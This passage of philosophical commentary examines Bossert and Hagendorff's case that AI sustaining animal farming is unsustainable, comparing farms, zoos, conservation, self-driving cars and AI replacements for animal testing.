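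A defender of the "kind" view can answer most of this. A dog who can't do arithmetic has not suffered a misfortune, but a person who has lost the ability to reason has. So the kind of being someone is already affects what counts as a loss to them and what others should do to help. Heart defects also occur in nature, and they are still defects. Calling a disability a misfortune doesn't insult the person who has it, because the view is meant to give that person equal standing. Nor is the view a prejudice in favour of *Homo sapiens*, since it would also include rational aliens.

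Nussbaum's capabilities approach makes it harder for Bossert and Hagendorff to dismiss this defence, because it uses what is characteristic of a species to decide what an individual animal needs. If comparing people with a "normal" human is suspect, it is not obvious why comparing a pig with a flourishing pig is acceptable. They could answer that Nussbaum uses species to decide *what* an individual is owed, whereas the "kind" view uses it to decide *whether* the individual is owed anything. That difference is real, but relying on it means accepting that appeals to what is normal for a species are not always a mistake.

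The "kind" view explains why losing one's reason is a misfortune, but not why only members of a rational kind can have claims of justice. On this view, a person who will never be able to reason is protected because other people can, while a pig gets no protection from her own ability to suffer. A defender can reply that justice is a practice of holding each other to account, and that a kind is the natural community for it. But then a person who can never take part in the practice is included only as a courtesy, which is less than most defenders want.

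### Where the justice argument is weakest

Bossert and Hagendorff conclude that all the arguments against including animals in the community of justice fail. Even if they are right, this does not prove that animals belong there. According to van Uffelen and colleagues, it is still disputed whether animals are owed justice or matter only as a means to something else.

There are at least two ways to argue that animals are owed justice. The first is that if every human is owed justice, including those who will never reason, then what qualifies them must be something all humans share. An obvious candidate is having a life that can go well or badly, and animals have that too. A defender of the "kind" view will say that being human is just as good a candidate, so this argument cannot settle the matter alone. The second is that many philosophers think justice governs how institutions treat those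 who live under them, and human rules determine where a farmed pig lives, what she eats and when she dies. Bossert and Hagendorff come close to this argument when they call domesticated animals part of human societies. They also point out that philosophers such as Mark Rowlands have extended John Rawls's theory of justice to animals, although Rawls left them out. Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and Rowlands argued that they should not know their species either.

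A practice can also be unjust without being unsustainable. Some societies kept slaves for centuries, and slavery would have been just as wrong if it could have lasted forever. Owe and Baum argue more generally that justice among people alive today, though important for other reasons, often has little to do with whether future generations can sustain themselves. They warn that many people now use "sustainable" to mean little more than "good".

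This is a particular difficulty for farmed animals. The usual worry is that people today will use up what future generations need. That applies to future elephants, who will need somewhere to live, but barely to future broiler chickens, who will exist only if farmers breed them. The chickens would be harmed by the lives farmers gave them rather than by a shortage of resources. The case for farmed animals therefore rests largely on justice in the present, which is the part of the Brundtland idea least concerned with sustaining things over time.

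Bossert and Hagendorff can reply that others already use "sustainable" in this broad sense. Van Wynsberghe's account includes justice within a generation, and the debate on sustainable AI treats discrimination by algorithms as a problem of social sustainability. Anyone who uses the word this way cannot exclude animals on the ground that their treatment has nothing to do with the future. This is a good reply, but it works only against people who accept the broad meaning. Those who use "sustainable" to mean "able to continue" can agree that factory farming is unjust without calling it unsustainable.

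In a footnote, Bossert and Hagendorff concede that justice within and between generations may not be the best foundation for sustainable development. They add that philosophers need to discuss further whether it suits an account that includes animals. Their whole argument depends on this foundation, because the first step assumes it. If the foundation fails, they can still use their basic argument about affected interests. That argument would support including animals in the debate, but it would not show that selling them is incompatible with sustainability.

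### Other accounts of sustainability

Owe and Baum include nonhumans without relying on justice. They argue that "sustainable" has no moral meaning until people specify what they want to sustain, for how long and with how much effort. For example, a sprinter runs at an unsustainable speed but does nothing wrong. Owe and Baum hold that people should sustain whatever is valuable for its own sake. They argue that this must include some nonhumans, because humans are not the only beings that feel pleasure and pain or have a drive to live. They disagree with each other about which nonhumans these are, and leave the question open.

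Owe and Baum also believe that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, so their priorities are very different from Bossert and Hagendorff's. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. After that, life from Earth can survive only in space, and only a technological civilization can take it there. Owe and Baum conclude that, for the present generation, long-term sustainability means keeping human civilization intact. They would give the same advice if only humans mattered, and it does little for farm animals alive today. Sustainability and a rejection of anthropocentrism are therefore not enough to support Bossert and Hagendorff's conclusions about farms. Those conclusions also require a duty to individual animals in the present, which Bossert and Hagendorff base on justice.

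Some ethicists have instead proposed a stricter test specifically for AI. They assess the environmental and social effects of how people build and run a system, and of what they use it for. A system that does well on only some of these four criteria has "thin" sustainability at best. To be sustainable in the "thick" sense, it must meet all the criteria that apply, and these ethicists doubt that any current system does.

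Under this test, a company could not call its barn cameras sustainable just because they run on solar power. Bossert and Hagendorff make the same point in their environmental argument. But the test measures social progress by improvements in human lives, so AI on a clean and fairly run dairy farm could in principle pass. If domesticated animals are members of society, as Bossert and Hagendorff maintain, the social part of the test would also have to cover what happens to the cows.

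## Which uses of AI pass and which fail

Bossert and Hagendorff judge a use of AI first by the practice it serves and then by what the system itself does. On this basis they reject AI on farms and, for the most part, in zoos. They approve of AI that protects wild animals, accept self-driving cars conditionally, and welcome AI that replaces animal experiments.

### Farms

Farm AI fails because it helps continue a practice that Bossert and Hagendorff consider unjust. They accept that it might reduce emissions, but an example with invented numbers shows that this makes little difference to the verdict.

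Suppose a dairy company keeps 1,000 cows, each causing 5 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year, for a total of 5,000 tonnes. The company installs an AI system that adjusts each cow's feed and cuts her emissions by 20%, to 4 tonnes. The savings make it profitable to expand the herd by 30%, to 1,300 cows. Total emissions are now 5,200 tonnes a year, 4% more than before.

Anyone worried about the climate has a reason to object to this. If the company instead keeps the herd at 1,000 cows, total emissions fall by 20%, to 4,000 tonnes. The climate objection then disappears, unless the company would otherwise have shrunk the herd to, say, 700 cows, which would have emitted only 3,500 tonnes. Bossert and Hagendorff would still object, because the company still treats 1,000 cows as products, which they think is incompatible with justice for the cows.

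Better welfare would not change the verdict either. In *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2023) imagine a system that confines animals closely but gives them many pleasures and very little pain. Someone who measures wellbeing only by pleasure and pain might praise it, while someone who thinks a good life also includes activities, choices and relationships might condemn it. Bossert and Hagendorff favour Nussbaum's capabilities approach, so they would condemn it, and they would also object that the animals were still for sale.

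In a footnote, Bossert and Hagendorff acknowledge that some farmers would deny treating their animals merely as products, but they leave the question aside. This is a gap, because their verdict depends on the word "merely". A farmer who sells a cow's milk but pays to care for her in old age is using her, but not merely as a product. Bossert and Hagendorff believe there are convincing arguments against this kind of farming too, but they don't set them out. Their reasoning doesn't rule out using the same sensors in an animal sanctuary, where nobody sells the animals.

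### Zoos and robot dolphins

AI in zoos and other animal entertainment fails as long as it perpetuates the exploitation of animals. Bossert and Hagendorff argue, as they do about farms, that the industry harms animals in many ways and conflicts with justice for them. Limiting the objection to AI that perpetuates exploitation allows exceptions, such as software that helps a zoo move its animals to a sanctuary.

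AI could also replace the animals. Edge Innovations, a Californian company, is developing robotic dolphins for marine parks. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, and Bossert advise caution about such replacements in *Are we ready for a multispecies Westworld?* (2023). They go through the usual defences of zoos and find that few apply to robots, whose main benefit would be entertainment. Robots are of limited use for research or conservation, and they may mislead visitors. A robot that behaves like a captive dolphin shows nothing about life in the wild, while one that behaves like a wild dolphin suggests that dolphins fare better in tanks than they do.

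Sebo and Bossert weigh this against two risks. Robots could make a park look more humane than it is and so help it justify keeping other animals. More advanced robots might also become sentient, and captivity could then harm them too, though Sebo and Bossert think the robots of 2023 almost certainly felt nothing. They are more favourable to cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, because the world needs an alternative to meat but can do without captive dolphins, real or artificial. They want safeguards on the robots rather than a ban, and do not think robots are an adequate substitute for phasing out zoos.

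A robot clearly does some good if a park buys it instead of a dolphin. Whether it does good overall depends on what the park would have done without it. If the park would have closed, the robot may keep it open and its other animals in tanks.

### Conservation

AI that protects wild animals passes, and Bossert and Hagendorff say that it may be at the core of sustainable AI. Their examples include TrailGuard AI, which uses hidden cameras to alert rangers to poachers, and Wildbook, which recognizes individual animals in photographs. They concede that such projects aim to save species rather than individuals, but say that individual animals benefit too. This is plausible for these tools, since a camera that leads rangers to a poacher may save a particular elephant.

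In other cases, conservationists protect a species by killing individuals. Coghlan and Parker describe AI traps that recognize "feral" animals and capture them or spray them with poison to protect endangered species. Data that scientists collect to protect an animal can also be used to harm it. In 2015, the government of Western Australia issued a kill order for a great white shark that it knew was nearby only because scientists had tagged it. The scientists objected that there was no evidence that the shark had threatened anyone.

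Bossert and Hagendorff do not discuss cases like these. Since they base justice on the claims of individuals, they would have to justify killing each animal with poison, and the benefit to another species would not be enough by itself. Their approval therefore makes sense for tools that protect the animals they track, but not for everything conservationists do with AI.

### Self-driving cars and buses

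Self-driving cars are a mixed case. Bossert and Hagendorff expect them to kill far fewer animals on the roads, but they think that private cars, like animal farming, are an unsustainable practice that AI can improve only to a degree. They would accept self-driving cars as sustainable on three conditions:

1. The cars bring about enormous reductions in carbon dioxide emissions.
2. They run on renewable energy.
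3. The production of their batteries does as little environmental and social harm as possible.

Even then, they remain doubtful, because cars take a lot of energy and material to make and take up space in cities where affordable housing is scarce. Self-driving public transport avoids much of this, so they think it can probably count as sustainable AI if it also hits fewer animals.

None of the three conditions concerns animals, although sparing animals is the reason for judging cars more leniently than farms. But Coghlan and Parker warn that developers could program cars to ignore birds, lizards and rabbits to increase speed or efficiency. They also report that in Volvo's Australian tests of its self-driving technology, kangaroos' hopping confused a system trained on animals in the northern hemisphere. A fourth condition seems necessary, that the cars reliably detect and avoid animals.

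Bossert and Hagendorff also leave open whether fewer road kills would outweigh the harm to humans and animals from making the cars and their AI. They don't consider that people might travel more if they no longer had to drive. With the same invented percentages as in the dairy example, cars that killed 20% fewer animals per kilometre would kill 4% more in total if people travelled 30% further.

### Do farms and cars face the same standard?

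Bossert and Hagendorff explain the difference by saying that self-driving cars benefit animals, whereas the animal industry harms them. But they judge the two cases by different comparisons. They count self-driving cars as a benefit because these cars kill fewer animals than human-driven ones. Farm AI might also turn out to benefit animals if they compared it with the same farm without AI, since a lame cow might be treated earlier, for example. Self-driving cars would count as harmful if the comparison were with having no cars at all, because they still kill animals.

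Bossert and Hagendorff could give a better explanation. Drivers do not need animals on the road, so software that prevented every collision would still leave them with everything they want from a car. A livestock farm has to use animals, however good its software is. AI could therefore in principle remove the injustice from driving but not from farming.

This explanation depends on the justice argument. Someone who accepts only the environmental argument has no reason to treat the two industries differently, and should approve of AI in either if it reduces total damage enough.

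### "People will farm these animals anyway"

Reformers reply that billions of animals will live on farms for the foreseeable future, whatever ethicists conclude, and that better monitoring can help them now. Some uses of automation support this. In *Human-animal interactions and machine-animal interactions in animals under human care*, a summary of the views of researchers and others who work with animals, one group pointed to robotic milking, which lets cows choose when to be milked and gives farmers more time for friendly contact with their cows.

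Many people also seem open to reform. Participants in the Australian study *You're opening Pandora's Box* broadly accepted fully automated poultry farming, as long as it protected the birds' welfare. Some thought removing people might even help the birds, because robots would not be cruel. *Animal-centred AI* takes a more demanding reformist position, calling for developers to build AI for farms around people's values about animals, including the idea that animals should have positive experiences and a good life as well as being spared harm.

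The main worry about reform is again that owners will crowd in more animals. An article in Nautilus explains that early detection of disease makes crowding less risky. Coghlan and Parker add that AI could make industrial farming harder to replace. They cite the animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins, who thinks it is too soon to know whether smart farming will be good or bad for animals overall. Coghlan and Parker suspect it will be bad because the main aim is efficient production.

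A government could deal with part of the problem by approving such systems only on farms that accept a strict limit on crowding. It would be harder to stop AI from making the industry more profitable and so prolonging it.

Even if the reformer is right that AI can spare a cow pain, this does not refute Bossert and Hagendorff's claim that farm AI is not sustainable. Their claim gives a government a reason not to subsidize farm AI as sustainable development, but they do not show that a farmer who will keep cows next year anyway should refuse a device that would spare them pain.

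### Automation and alienation

In *From MilkingBots to RoboDolphins* (2024), Bossert and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argue that AI changes relations between humans and animals in two ways, and that these changes matter morally. Automation takes over work with animals, mainly on farms. Replacement puts artificial animals in the place of living ones, mainly in zoos, homes and laboratories. Bossert and Coeckelbergh also say in the paper's full title that AI "enables alienation towards animals".

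Some farms may eventually have almost no people on them, according to *A Step Too Far?*, another study of Australian attitudes. Coghlan and Parker suggest this could make the animals' lives worse in several ways. Farmers who spend less time with animals may not notice what an individual animal needs. Animals that rarely see people may be more frightened when someone has to handle them. A company could also use AI to tell its contract farmers exactly how and when to care for the animals, much as Amazon directs its warehouse workers. Farmers would then have less room to use their own judgement.

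These effects depend on what automation replaces. A dairy farmer who knows each of the cows may give them something a machine cannot. A hen in a shed of many thousands has no such relationship to lose, and she may be better off with a robot if the workers are rough.

### AI in place of animal experiments

Bossert and Hagendorff mention laboratories only in a footnote, where they write that AI has strong potential to replace many of the animals in invasive experiments. One way is to train a model on past safety test results, so that it learns which chemical structures tend to be toxic and can predict a new compound's effects. These results often come from animals, but a good model can reduce the need for new experiments.

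American regulators have moved in this direction. On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026), which regulates medicines in the United States, issued a rule clarifying that companies can, where appropriate, use non-animal methods to test a drug's safety before trying it in humans. The rule replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests", the wording that Congress adopted in December 2022, according to the campaign group Rise for Animals in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026).

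The new definition covers computer modelling, tests on cells and "organ chips", small devices containing living cells that imitate an organ. Of these, AI fits naturally only in computer modelling, though it can also help to analyse the results of the others. The definition still includes tests on living animals, so the rule permits replacing them without requiring it. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) points out that a company must still persuade the FDA that its method is reliable, to the same standard of evidence as before.

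According to 2025 FDA figures cited by Nexithon Technologies, a typical programme to develop a monoclonal antibody, a common type of biological drug, uses 144 monkeys or other primates at up to $50,000 each. That comes to as much as $7.2 million, so companies have a financial reason to switch as well as a moral one.

Progress is uneven, however. In 2025 the FDA published a plan to reduce animal testing, and RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that experts saw an impact after one year. They also expected difficulty in using the new methods on a larger scale and getting other countries to agree on them. Without that agreement, a company that sells a drug worldwide may have to run an animal test because one major regulator insists on it. RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing* reports that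 industry and laboratory-animal groups have asked the FDA for flexibility over when to rely on animals for cancer drugs.

AI could also increase the number of animal experiments. Coghlan and Parker note that it may help companies design many more drugs and vaccines, which they would have to test on animals to win approval. As with the dairy herd, using fewer animals for each drug does not guarantee using fewer in total. But unlike the dairy company, a laboratory could in principle stop using animals and still do its job, so Bossert and Hagendorff can welcome AI in laboratories and reject it on farms.

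### Should ethicists count harms or benefits?

Coghlan and Parker adapted a scheme by the animal welfare scientist David Fraser to sort the ways in which AI can harm animals into five categories:

- **Intentional harm that is illegal or widely condemned.** Poachers have tried to hack the tracking data of protected animals, including Bengal tigers.
- **Intentional harm that is legal or widely accepted.** A farm uses AI to confine its animals more closely.
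- **Unintentional direct harm.** An automated system gives an animal the wrong dose of medicine, and nobody notices until the animal falls ill.
- **Unintentional indirect harm.** Mining and energy production for AI destroy habitats, or recommendation systems spread videos that encourage cruelty.
- **Forgone benefits.** Drug companies neglect AI for veterinary medicine because other products are more profitable.

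In *Benefitting Nonhuman Animals with AI*, Bossert (2023) responded that ethicists should also ask how AI can give animals good lives, and showed how benefits could fit into the same scheme. The category of forgone benefits does not fully address her point, because it mostly covers ways to avoid harms that humans already cause. She also feared that a focus on harm could encourage a "reductionist" view of animals, as beings whose lives go well as long as nothing bad happens to them.

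Coghlan and Parker (2024), in *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI*, agreed that a list of benefits would be valuable. They denied that their approach was reductionist, since they already counted the loss of good things, such as play and companionship, as harm. They gave two reasons to keep a separate list of harms.

The first is that duties not to harm apply to more people and organizations. A company that makes delivery drones may have no particular duty to improve the lives of ravens, but it should avoid driving them from their nests. Coghlan and Parker acknowledge that some moral theorists, such as utilitarians, deny that duties to help are weaker. For a utilitarian, failing to prevent suffering can be as bad as causing it.

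Their second reason is that AI regulation increasingly works by assessing risks, so regulators can use a list of harms. Their example was the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft. The final Act left animals out, so the approach has not yet worked there, but narrower laws show that regulators can act on particular harms to animals. Britain requires social media platforms to look for and remove illegal videos of animal cruelty, and Brazil has fined Meta for failing to take down posts about illegal wildlife trading, according to ADM+S's *Animals in the machine*. It is hard to imagine a similar law that fined a company for failing to make animals happier.

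Coghlan and Parker also worry that too much talk of benefits could help companies expand their use of AI without looking closely at the harms. The invented dairy company could truthfully advertise that its system detects illness sooner and not mention the 300 extra cows.
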